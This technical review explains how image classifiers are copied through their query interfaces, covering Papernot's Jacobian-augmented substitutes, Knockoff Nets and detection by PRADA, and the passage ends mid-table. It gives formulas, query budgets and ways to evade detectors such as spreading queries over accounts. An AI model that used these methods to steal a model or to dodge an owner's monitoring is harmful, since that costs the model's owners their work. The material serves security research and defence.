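# Copying image classifiers through their query interfaces: Papernot substitutes, Knockoff Nets and active-learning extraction

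## How a classifier can be copied through its query interface

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat or dog. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, that the developer fits to labelled example images. Collecting the images and fitting the weights costs money, so many owners keep the weights secret and only let outsiders send in images and read the answers. Model extraction, also called model stealing, means using those answers to build a copy. The classifier under attack is the *victim model* and the attacker's copy is the *substitute model*. The substitute usually reproduces the victim's behaviour without containing its weights, which researchers call functionality stealing.

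Three lines of work laid the foundations for copying image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained substitutes to find inputs that fool the victim, Knockoff Nets (2019) copied larger classifiers by querying them with unrelated photographs, and two 2020 projects used active learning to choose more informative queries for training the substitute. All of them follow much the same procedure.

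### What a query returns

A classifier with K classes computes a raw score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into a *probability vector*, K non-negative numbers that add up to 1, for example cat 0.70, fox 0.25, dog 0.05. The owner can return the whole vector or only the top class, "cat", which is called a *hard label*. The vector is more useful to a copyist because it also shows that the victim classifier gave this cat image a fairly high probability of being a fox. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access: the top label, the top label with its score, the top few labels with their scores, the full vector, and the raw scores before softmax.

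A paid prediction service runs the classifier on its own servers and charges by the image. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* listed a rate of $1 per thousand images in July 2026 for the first million images a customer sent for labelling each month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed a comparable rate of $1.50 per thousand in September 2025, after a free first thousand.

Commercial services do not always return the full probability vector that textbooks describe. The sample output in AWS's *detect_labels* documentation gives one photograph the labels lighthouse (98.5), rock (79.2) and sea (75.1). These confidences add up to more than 100 because the service lists the things in the picture instead of picking one class. Google's custom single-label classifiers return one label and its score, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models*,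 while a batch job produces a file with every label and its score. An attack that researchers have tried only on full probability vectors may therefore need changes before it works against a given product.

### The query-and-train loop

The attacker's procedure has three steps, which some attacks repeat:

1. Choose some images.
2. Send them to the victim and record its answers. The images and answers together form the *query set*.
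3. Train the substitute on those pairs, as if the answers were correct labels.

In the repeating versions, the attacker uses the half-trained substitute to decide which images to send next.

Training means adjusting the substitute's weights until its outputs resemble the recorded ones. Write f for the victim, f̂ for the substitute, and x₁ to xₙ for the images. The usual quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy

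L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) log f̂ₖ(xᵢ),

where k runs over the classes. For the cat above, the loss is smallest when the substitute also outputs 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the victim returns only "cat", every term but one drops out, and training pushes the substitute towards complete certainty that the picture shows a cat. The hint about the fox is gone, and the attacker has to recover it from other queries, if at all.

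The attacker never needs the true labels but does need images, and attacks differ most in where these come from. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts the attackers' images into four kinds: images from the same distribution as the victim's training data, images of the same subject from elsewhere, images of unrelated subjects, and purely synthetic images.

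This closely resembles knowledge distillation, a standard way to compress a large network (the teacher) into a small one (the student) by training the student on the teacher's outputs. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, someone distilling a model can normally look inside the teacher and use its original training data. An attacker can do neither, and may receive only hard labels. Attackers can still use some distillation techniques. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, trained their substitutes with a distillation "temperature", a setting that flattens the victim's probabilities so that the small ones count for more.

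### Three things an attacker may want

The most ambitious goal is to recover the model's parameters. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this for logistic regression, a simple two-class model with one weight for each of d input features plus a constant. Each returned confidence value gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters, so d + 1 queries recover the whole model. The paper's test models took 41 queries on average, which would have cost under ten cents on Google's platform at the time.

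Jagielski and colleagues point out that a deep network's exact weights cannot be recovered from its inputs and outputs, even in principle. In the common ReLU type of network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. An attacker can at best obtain a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output on every possible input, and even that can take too many queries to be practical. They construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input feature can have. With 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network 12 units wide can require about four billion queries. This is a worst case, and the same team recovered ordinary two-layer networks directly, though they assumed access to the raw scores at 64-bit precision.

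A thief with commercial motives needs only a classifier that does the victim's job about as well. Jagielski and colleagues simulated this kind of theft at a large scale. Their victim had 193 million parameters and was trained on a billion Instagram images. It classified 84.2% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The attacker sent it a tenth of ImageNet's public training images, about 130,000, which would cost $130 at the AWS rate above. The best substitute reached 64.5% accuracy, while the baseline trained on ImageNet's own labels, with the same extra training on unlabelled images, reached 62.5%. Training on the victim's answers therefore produced a better classifier than training on the benchmark's labels, though the copy was still almost 20 percentage points less accurate than the victim.

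Other attackers want the copy only as a stand-in to practise on. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it; ε denotes the size of the alteration, often the most that any single pixel may change. Such examples are much easier to make when the attacker can inspect the model's weights, as with the substitute. The attacker makes them on the substitute and hopes they will fool the victim too. The *transfer rate* is the share of them that the victim also misclassifies. (Oliynyk and colleagues instead count how often the alteration changes the victim's answer. If the victim already got an image wrong, an alteration with no effect would count as a success under the first definition and a failure under the second.) Jagielski and colleagues call this kind of extraction reconnaissance, as opposed to theft. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and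 Luan, 2026) likewise treats extraction as a step towards other attacks, including the recovery of private training data.

### Accuracy and agreement

An attacker who wants to steal a model needs something different from a substitute than one who wants to prepare further attacks, so success is measured in two ways. *Accuracy* is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. *Agreement*, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test images to which the substitute and victim give the same label, right or wrong.

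Suppose the victim and the substitute each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on all 100. If they fail on the same 20 images but choose different wrong labels, they agree on 80. If they fail on different images, exactly one of them is right on 40 images, so they agree on 60. More generally, two models with accuracies a and b agree on a fraction of the images between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

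For the ImageNet example above, where the two models have accuracies of 64.5% and 84.2%, those bounds allow agreement anywhere from 48.7% to 80.3%. If both models are 99% accurate, the range is 98% to 100%, and the distinction between accuracy and agreement hardly matters. On an easy dataset, a substitute can therefore look faithful to its target just because it has learned the task.

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a substitute can match its victim on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by giving the attacker every advantage, including the victim's exact training setup. Models trained repeatedly in this way were about 90% accurate but agreed on only 93.4% of test images, because each run starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement only to 93.7%, since the arithmetic of graphics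 processors also varies slightly. With nothing fixed, the models agreed on just 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images of random noise. A substitute with 93% agreement on this task's test images is therefore about as good as training can make it, but it may still behave quite differently from the victim on unusual inputs, which matter most to an attacker who uses the substitute to prepare further attacks.

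### Counting queries

Agreement and accuracy measure what the attacker gets, while the attacker's effort is usually measured in queries. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish two quantities that the literature conflates. The *query budget* is the most queries an attacker can make before the money runs out, a quota applies or the owner notices. The *query count* is the number that the attack actually uses. An attack is practical only when its count fits within the budget, but many papers pick a round number of queries without saying which of the two it represents.

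At the prices above, cost alone would rarely stop an attacker. Most of the experiments in the 2025 review used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and 50,000 images cost $50 at the AWS rate. Attacks that use only synthetic images need more queries. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, cite one that took 20 million to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of tiny images. That many queries would cost $13,200 if sent to AWS within a single month. Detection seems to be the tighter limit. Oliynyk and colleagues mention a monitoring defence that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. They also mention a survey of practitioners in which outsiders could not query most of the deployed models at all.

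Query counts alone are not a fair way to rank attacks, because the attackers may have started with different resources and received different answers. Of two papers that each report 10,000 queries, one may have an attacker who sent images from the victim's own training distribution, received full probability vectors and started from a substitute pretrained on photographs, while the other's attacker sent unrelated images, received hard labels and started from an untrained substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's images, the type of answer and whether the substitute shares the victim's architecture, which makes 24 combinations. They consider a comparison fair only within one combination. No combination contains more than 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations are empty. Papers within a combination can still differ in the substitute's starting weights,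 which 29 of the 47 do not report.

The difficulty of the victim's task also matters, so the review divides the number of queries by the size of the victim's training set. Most attacks use between 0.01 and 1 query per training image, but those with synthetic images need at least 100. Transfer rates are even harder to compare than query counts, because a larger alteration fools a model more easily however good the substitute is. In the 12 papers whose settings the reviewers tabulated, the largest permitted ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

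The review mostly recommends fuller reporting. Authors should give the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the victim, and the victim's own accuracy, and they should count any validation images the victim labelled. Oksuz and colleagues, who study attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its answers, add that reporting only the end point leaves out too much. They recommend plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same agreement.

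In an older experiment, Jagielski and colleagues showed the benefit of this by attacking a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways. One substitute trained only on the images that the attacker had sent to the victim. The other used MixMatch, which also learns from unlabeled images, so it could train on the rest of the victim's training images without querying the victim about them. The two substitutes agreed with the victim as follows:

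| Substitute trained on | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Queried and unlabelled images (MixMatch) | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

The gap is 35 points in the first column and under 7 in the last, so the advantage a paper reports depends on which column it uses. MixMatch does better with 250 queries than plain training does with 4,000, so it needs less than a sixteenth as many queries to reach the same agreement. But this requires the attacker to hold tens of thousands of images from the victim's own training set, which a query count doesn't show. Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank extraction methods across papers for much the same reason, that too many other things change along with the method.

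## Papernot et al.: training a substitute to find adversarial examples

Earlier methods for crafting adversarial examples needed either the victim's weights or a large labelled dataset to train a substitute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016; conference version 2017), Papernot, Jha and colleagues avoided both requirements by having the victim label images that they had generated themselves. They wanted the substitute's *decision boundaries*, the borders in the space of possible images where the predicted class changes, to roughly match the victim's, and did not need the substitute to be a good classifier.

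### What the attacker starts with

The attacker receives only hard labels and does not know the victim's architecture or training images. But the attacker knows what the classifier is for, which is enough to pick a suitable type of network and collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit from 0 to 9. Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded to stay within these limits.

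A hundred seed images are too few to train the substitute, so the attacker needs more images to send to the victim. Sending every possible image is infeasible, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ different grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Papernot and colleagues first tried random (Gaussian) noise, but substitutes trained on the victim's outputs for noise did not learn the task. They attributed this to noise not representing the kind of input the victim classifies.

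### Growing the query set

Their solution, *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*, makes new queries by nudging old ones. In each round the attacker trains a substitute from scratch on all the images labelled so far, and then uses it to make the next queries:

1. For each image x, take the victim's label c and compute how the substitute's output for class c would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These derivatives are one row of the substitute's Jacobian matrix, which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel.
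2. Keep only the sign of each derivative, multiply it by a small step λ, and add the result to x.
3. Add the new images to the set, for the victim to label in the next round.

With S_ρ for the set in round ρ and f̂ for the substitute, the rule is

S_ρ₊₁ = S_ρ ∪ { x + λ · sgn(∇ₓ f̂_c(x)) : x ∈ S_ρ }.

With λ = 0.1 and pixels between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 or 0.3. The new picture still resembles a digit, but it differs from the original in a direction that the substitute's output is sensitive to. The victim's label for the new picture then confirms or corrects the substitute's prediction.

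Every round doubles the set, so n seeds require n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, ten rounds require 100 · 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced this number with reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from a list of any length so that each has the same chance of being chosen. They let the set double for three rounds and then added only 400 new images in each of the other seven, for a total of 100 · 2³ + 400 · 7 = 3,600 queries, about a twenty-eighth as many.

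The same paper also made the step change sign periodically:

λ_ρ = λ · (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋.

With τ = 3, the step is positive for three rounds, then negative for three, and keeps alternating. After several steps in one direction, many pixels are pure black or white and can't move further, which the researchers thought might explain why reversing direction helped. Reversing also changes which inputs the queries explore, because positive steps raise the substitute's confidence in the label and negative steps lower it. When the victim was a neural network for handwritten digits, alternation raised agreement from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, which was still better than the original method, even though that method used far more queries. Neither refinement helped a neural-network substitute copy a decision tree, a classifier that applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to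 pixel values. Agreement fell from 62.75% to 61.10% with alternation, and to 48.62% with both refinements.

### From substitute to adversarial example

To craft the adversarial examples, the attacker can use the *fast gradient sign method*, which Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, had introduced earlier with other colleagues. It takes an image x with correct label y and computes

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓ L(f̂(x), y)),

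where L is the substitute's training loss. Every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction makes the substitute more wrong. This needs one gradient calculation and no search, so an attacker can make thousands of examples quickly. Papernot and colleagues also tried a slower method that changes a few pixels a lot, and found similar transfer rates for alterations of the same total size.

To explain why an alteration computed on one network fools another, the researchers tested whether the signs of the substitute's and victim's gradients were statistically independent. If the signs match at every pixel, the method produces the same alteration for both networks. The test statistic was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and at least 61,403 for every substitute, so the signs were clearly related. The matches were concentrated in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. However, the statistic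 does not predict how well a given substitute will do, since the one with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate.

### Tests on hosted classifiers

The first victim was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose architecture they could not see. They attacked it twice, starting once from 150 MNIST test images and once from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitutes reached 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy, and their transfer rates at ε = 0.3 were 84.24% and 78.72%. The substitute that started from hand-drawn digits was 14 points less accurate, but its transfer rate was less than 6 points lower.

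They then uploaded the same digits to Amazon's and Google's prediction services, which each produced a classifier with about 92% accuracy. This time they also tried logistic regression as the substitute, a much simpler model than a neural network. The transfer rates at ε = 0.3 were:

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
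|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The result in the abstracts is for logistic regression substitutes after 800 queries. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, so the simple substitute happened to be the same type of model as the victim, and models of this type are especially easy to fool. Google did not disclose its method.

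These were commercial services, but the researchers had trained all three victims themselves, on their own accounts. Although they could not see how the services built the models, they knew what the training images looked like, and all their seeds except the trackpad digits came from the same collection. The rates also count images that the victim would have misclassified anyway, about 5% of images at MetaMind and 8% at Amazon and Google.

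An ε of 0.3 is also a large change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it allows any pixel to change by almost a third of the full range, enough to turn a black background dark grey. People can still read the digits, as Papernot et al. point out, but they can also see the alteration. Against a digit classifier that the team trained locally, the transfer rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5, which suggests that the headline success rate depends heavily on the size of the alteration. Of the 12 papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated, seven included tests at an ε of 0.03 or below.

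### Does a better substitute transfer better?

The traffic-sign test used colour images of 43 kinds of German road sign and a victim that the researchers trained on their own machine. Two substitutes that started from 1,000 seed images reached 71.42% accuracy, and one that started from 500 reached 60.12%. At ε = 0.3, transfer rates ranged from 64.24% to 69.03%, and adversarial examples from the least accurate substitute transferred as well as those from the others or better. (The team had rescaled these images by their standard deviation, so this ε is not directly comparable with the one for digits.) Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate are not strongly correlated.

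Three substitutes are weak evidence for that, and the paper's digit experiments suggest the opposite. Among nine substitute architectures compared at ε = 0.4, the three least accurate (69% to 71%) also had the three lowest transfer rates (43% to 54%). Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate works out to about 0.88. Those three were the only ones without convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, so architecture may explain both their low accuracy and their low transfer rates.

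Later work gives the claim better support. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) repeated the traffic-sign attack with more carefully tuned training. The substitute had only 39.6% agreement with the victim, yet all of its adversarial examples fooled the victim. Replacing the Jacobian step with random colour changes raised agreement by 24 points, but the share of examples that made the victim predict a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker fell from 59% to under 10%. A substitute can evidently learn either the victim's answers on ordinary pictures or its weaknesses without learning the other.

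Juuti and colleagues disagreed with Papernot and colleagues' claim that architecture has limited impact. They paired victims and substitutes of five different depths, and 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs had lower transfer rates than the matched ones. Robustness does not seem to be a useful guide for choosing a substitute. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by how well they resisted direct attack. For the nine attacks tested, the correlation between a model's resistance and the transfer of adversarial examples made on it lay between −0.5 and 0.5.

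### Gradient masking

The attack also exposed a weakness in some defences of the time. An attacker who holds a model's weights uses its gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. These defences make the gradient almost zero around the training images, so the fast gradient sign method can't find a useful direction. Papernot and colleagues call this *gradient masking*. But the decision boundaries can stay about where they were, and a small change in the right direction still crosses one. A substitute learns the victim's labels without copying its flat gradients, so the attacker can use the substitute's gradient to alter an image and then send that image to the victim.

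Papernot et al. tested the substitute attack against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on softened probabilities. The defence blocked the fast gradient sign method when they computed the alteration directly on the defended digit classifier, but the classifier still misclassified adversarial examples computed on a substitute.

Adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly, gave a more mixed result. With ε = 0.15 in training and 0.3 in the attack, alterations computed from the victim's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those computed from a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The attacker with less information did better, as one would expect if the defence hid the gradient more than it moved the decision boundaries.

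When the victim was adversarially trained with ε = 0.3, only 1.31% of adversarial examples made at the same ε transferred to it, although 93.55% fooled the substitute they were made on. Raising the attack's ε to 0.4 increased the transfer rate to only 10.30%. Adversarial training is therefore an effective defence against this attack, at least for digits and alterations of about the size used in training. The experiment used a local model because Google's service gave customers no way to generate fresh adversarial examples during training. A cruder defence on Google's service, which added a large batch of adversarial examples to the training data, left the victim misclassifying 100% of the adversarial examples after six rounds of augmentation.

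### Spotting the queries

Jacobian augmentation leaves a pattern in the query log because each synthetic image lies a fixed step from its parent. For a 784-pixel digit and λ = 0.1, the straight-line distance is 0.1 · √784 = 2.8, or slightly less if some pixels reach the end of their range. PRADA, the detector Juuti and colleagues describe in the paper of the same name, looks for this regularity.

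For each client, PRADA measures the distance from every new image to the nearest earlier one that received the same label. To save memory, it compares new images only with a subset of earlier ones that are reasonably far apart. Distances between an ordinary client's images roughly follow a bell curve, while an attacker's cluster at a few values. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it drops the outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. If the statistic falls below a threshold set by the owner, PRADA raises an alarm.

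The detector caught the Papernot attack after 120 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs, with no false alarms from simulated ordinary clients. The attacks started with 100 seed images for digits and 430 for traffic signs, so the detector raised the alarm almost as soon as the attacker began sending synthetic images. A substitute trained only on the seeds had 40.0% agreement with the digit classifier and 4.8% with the traffic-sign classifier.

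An attacker who knows about the detector can pad the log with dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 attack queries to a digit classifier would take at least 14,274 dummies, and they tried but failed to generate dummy images that worked. Spreading the queries over many accounts is easier, and Papernot and colleagues had already suggested it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adds that a detector based on pixel distances is vulnerable to attackers who disguise the similarity between their queries.

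Newer tests suggest that PRADA works mainly on the kind of attack it was designed for. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *D-ADD* that it could barely tell ordinary customers from attackers who sent natural photographs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports average detection rates for PRADA between 16% and 66% in five tests on traffic to language models.

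### Using the method to copy larger classifiers

Papernot and colleagues designed their method to find adversarial examples, but later researchers also tried using it to steal a working classifier. With about 100,000 queries and ten seeds per class, Juuti and colleagues reached 95.1% agreement with the target on digits but only 16.9% on traffic signs. Their traffic-sign test was harder than the original, partly because no physical sign appeared in both the seeds and the test images. They also found that if the substitute changes little between rounds, successive steps produce overlapping images that add no information. Stepping towards randomly chosen classes and tuning the training raised agreement on signs to 47.6%. Random colour changes, which do not use the Jacobian, raised it to 62.5%.

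Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, ran six rounds from 100 seeds against four classifiers, and also trained substitutes on pure noise. SVHN in the table below is a set of photographed house numbers. The accuracies were:

| Dataset | Victim | Jacobian augmentation | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 62.65% | 37.59% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 17.16% | 77.68% |
| Traffic signs | 97.43% | 12.80% | 18.61% |
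| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 25.11% | 10.00% |

On house numbers and traffic signs, the method did worse than the noise that Papernot and colleagues had abandoned. Kariyappa and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to queries that stay too close to the seeds, and they saw no further gain after six rounds. Their attacker received full probability vectors, so a lack of information in the answers does not explain the results. Both re-tests step along the gradient of the loss, which points in the opposite direction to the original formula with a positive λ. The re-tests may therefore understate what the alternating version could do, though probably not by enough to turn a CIFAR-10 copy with 25% accuracy into a good one.

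The choice of seed images may matter more than the rule for generating more images from them. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which Papernot co-wrote, found that access to images from the victim's own data distribution mattered more than other factors, including the attacker's policy for choosing queries. The attackers had this access in the MetaMind attack because they started with 150 MNIST test images.

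Recent papers treat the method as a landmark and a standard test, but rarely as a strong way to steal a classifier. Wang and Luan call it seminal and consider such attacks still feasible when the victim returns only hard labels. Mei and colleagues set it aside because it is a tool for finding adversarial examples and its copies are much less accurate than those of other attacks. Researchers still use it to test watermarks, which are hidden signals meant to reveal that a model is a stolen copy. *DeepTracer* (2025) includes the original method among its test attacks, and *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) runs the variant by Juuti and colleagues with up to 50,000 queries.

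Researchers still study the original aim of fooling a victim through a substitute. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) also trains a substitute on a hidden model's answers, but it gradually shrinks the region it searches for an adversarial example. It proves that this procedure finds an example that fools the victim within a fixed number of iterations, under assumptions about the substitute that it describes as mild. Papernot and colleagues could only measure how often their examples transferred.

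## Knockoff Nets: copying a classifier with unrelated photographs

Jacobian-based augmentation needs seed images from the victim's domain and makes poor copies of classifiers for tasks much harder than digit recognition. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz removed the need for seed images in *Knockoff Nets* (2019). Their attacker queries the victim with photographs from a large public collection, and they call the resulting substitute a *knockoff*. Because the attacker's aim is theft, they measured success by the knockoff's accuracy on the victim's own test images.

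### What the attacker knows

The attacker receives a full probability vector for every image but does not know the victim's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. If output 17 of a bird classifier stands for "indigo bunting", the attacker might see a probability of 0.8 for output 17 but not the name of the species.

The knockoff starts as a network trained on ImageNet. The attacker trains it further on the victim's answers with the cross-entropy loss given earlier.

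When a bird classifier is given a photograph of a dog, none of its classes is correct, but it must still spread its probabilities over 200 species, and the knockoff learns to reproduce those probabilities. Many of the resulting pairs of image and label make no sense to a person, but they are still useful for training, presumably because they reveal which visual features push the victim towards which class.

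Orekondy and colleagues built four victims from ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, also pretrained on ImageNet. One classified 256 kinds of object (the Caltech256 dataset), another 200 bird species, another 67 kinds of indoor scene, and the last five grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The queries came from ImageNet's 1.2 million images or from 550,000 images in OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr. For comparison, the researchers also made a pool of 2.2 million images that included the victims' training data.

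The photographs were more relevant to some victim classifiers than to others. ImageNet has categories for 42% of the Caltech256 classes, 15% of the indoor scenes, 1% of the bird species and none of the retinopathy grades. But it contains many other bird species, so the bird classifier still received some relevant pictures.

### Choosing photographs at random or by reward

The simplest strategy is to draw photographs at random, without repeats. This can waste many queries on photographs of dogs when the victim model classifies only birds, so Orekondy and colleagues also designed an adaptive strategy that learns which kinds of photograph are worth sending.

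It relies on the labels that come with the public collection, which need not match the victim's classes. The attacker arranges these labels in a tree, with broad groups near the top and single labels such as "goldfinch" at the bottom. For ImageNet, the researchers made 30 groups by clustering labels whose images look alike. To pick a query, the attacker starts at the top, chooses a branch at random at each fork, and sends images with the label at the bottom.

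Each branch z has a score H(z), which determines its probability relative to the other branches at the same fork:

π(z) = e^H(z) / Σ_z′ e^H(z′).

At the start, every label is equally likely. Once the victim has answered, the attacker computes a reward r, compares it with the recent average r̄, and updates the scores along the path:

- for the chosen branch, H(z) increases by α(r − r̄)(1 − π(z));
- for each alternative z′, H(z′) decreases by α(r − r̄)π(z′).

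The step size α is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has chosen that branch. If goldfinch pictures earn more than the average reward, the attacker will send more of them, and more from the group that contains them. This is the *gradient bandit* algorithm, a standard way to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. (The paper prints a plus sign in the rule for the alternatives, apparently by mistake. With two equally likely branches, both scores would then change by the same amount and the attacker would learn nothing.)

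The reward can combine three quantities. *Certainty* is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, so an answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A confident answer suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule in active learning, selects uncertain examples instead. *Diversity* adds up how far each class's probability exceeds its recent average, which keeps the attacker from repeatedly sending one kind of picture. The third quantity is the knockoff's loss on the new image, which rewards choosing pictures where the knockoff does not yet imitate the victim. The attacker rescales each quantity to lie between 0 and 1 before adding them. When the queries run out, the attacker retrains the knockoff on the whole query set.

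### Accuracy after 60,000 queries

The knockoffs reached the following accuracies:

| Query images and strategy | Caltech256 | Birds | Indoor scenes | Retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| ImageNet, random | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 76.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenImages, random | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| OpenImages, adaptive | 74.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 47.7% |
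| Pool with victims' data, random | 76.6% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 48.9% |
| Pool with victims' data, adaptive | 82.7% | 74.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% |

Knockoffs trained on random photographs from either public collection reached between 0.81 and 0.96 of the victim's accuracy. This ratio overstates how well the retinopathy copies did, because guessing among five equally common grades gives 20% accuracy. The victim scored 38.1 points above guessing, and the random ImageNet knockoff scored 27.7 points above it. The knockoff therefore kept 73% of the victim's margin over guessing, compared with 82% of its total accuracy.

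The adaptive strategy improved accuracy in ten of the twelve comparisons in Orekondy and colleagues' table, although they write that it did so consistently across all victims. It lowered accuracy in the other two, both on retinopathy, where accuracy with ImageNet queries fell from 47.7% to 44.6%. The researchers note elsewhere that this victim gives confident predictions for every image, so the certainty reward doesn't separate good queries from bad ones. The test set had only 1,000 images, so some of the three-point drop could be chance.

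The adaptive strategy did best with the pool that contained the victims' own training images. On birds, it needed only 10,000 queries to match the 68.3% that random selection reached with 60,000. But the top level of that pool's tree grouped images by source dataset, so the attacker could find the victim's data by learning to prefer one branch. With only public photographs, the two strategies differed by less than one point in four of eight comparisons. The largest gain was 4.5 points, on birds with OpenImages.

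Architecture mattered less than one might expect. A ResNet-34 knockoff copied a VGG-16 victim about as well as a VGG-16 knockoff copied a ResNet-34 victim. Larger knockoffs generally did better, and AlexNet, the oldest and simplest network tested, did worst.

### A commercial face service

The researchers also copied a commercial service that finds faces in a picture and returns attributes for each face, with confidence values. They sent it up to 30,000 images, chosen at random from two collections of faces, which cost about $30. The knockoffs reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

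This attacker knew more than the one in the main experiments. The researchers knew what the outputs meant. They also knew that the service returns nothing for a picture without a face, so unrelated photographs would have been useless. They had no access to the service's test data, so they made test sets of about 5,000 images by checking the service's answers by hand. If they missed an error, a knockoff that repeated it would be scored as correct. The $30 leaves out the cost of training and of gathering the face images.

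### How much depends on pretrained networks

Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the random attack with 100,000 ImageNet images. Their substitutes reached 0.97 times the victim's accuracy on Caltech256 and about 0.91 times on birds, close to the original results. On retinopathy the ratio was 0.75, compared with 0.82 in the original experiment, which they attributed to the different victim and its different answers. They also attacked a traffic-sign classifier with 98.1% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.6%, and the substitutes reached 94.8% and 88.2%. Papernot's method had produced far worse copies on both tasks.

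In all these experiments, the victim and the substitute started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so they had a lot in common before the first query. Most of the queries came from ImageNet too. Atli and colleagues next attacked two smaller victims that they had trained from scratch. A five-layer traffic-sign classifier had 91.5% accuracy, but its substitutes reached only 54.5% and 56.2%. A nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier had 84.5% accuracy, and its substitutes reached 61.4% and 64.7%. The substitutes therefore had between 0.59 and 0.76 of their victims' accuracy.

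A mismatch in architecture does not explain the drop by itself, because VGG-16 substitutes still reached 90.1% and 82.9% against the pretrained ResNet victims. But the smaller victims also differed in training method and took smaller images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Small victims are not always hard to copy. *DeepTracer*, the 2025 watermarking study, ran the Knockoff attack on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.7% accuracy, and a much deeper substitute of a different design reached 79.0%.

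### Truncated answers as a defence

An owner can make copying harder by returning less than the full probability vector. Orekondy and colleagues tested this on Caltech256 with ImageNet queries. When the probabilities were rounded to two decimals, the knockoff kept 99% of the accuracy it reached with full vectors. It kept 96% with only the top five classes, 91% with the top two, and between 76% and 84% with hard labels, depending on the number of queries.

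They concluded that truncation barely affects the attack. That seems fair for rounding and for the top five classes, but hard labels cost the knockoff roughly a fifth of its accuracy, and Atli and colleagues found much larger losses:

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Substitute, full vectors | Substitute, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
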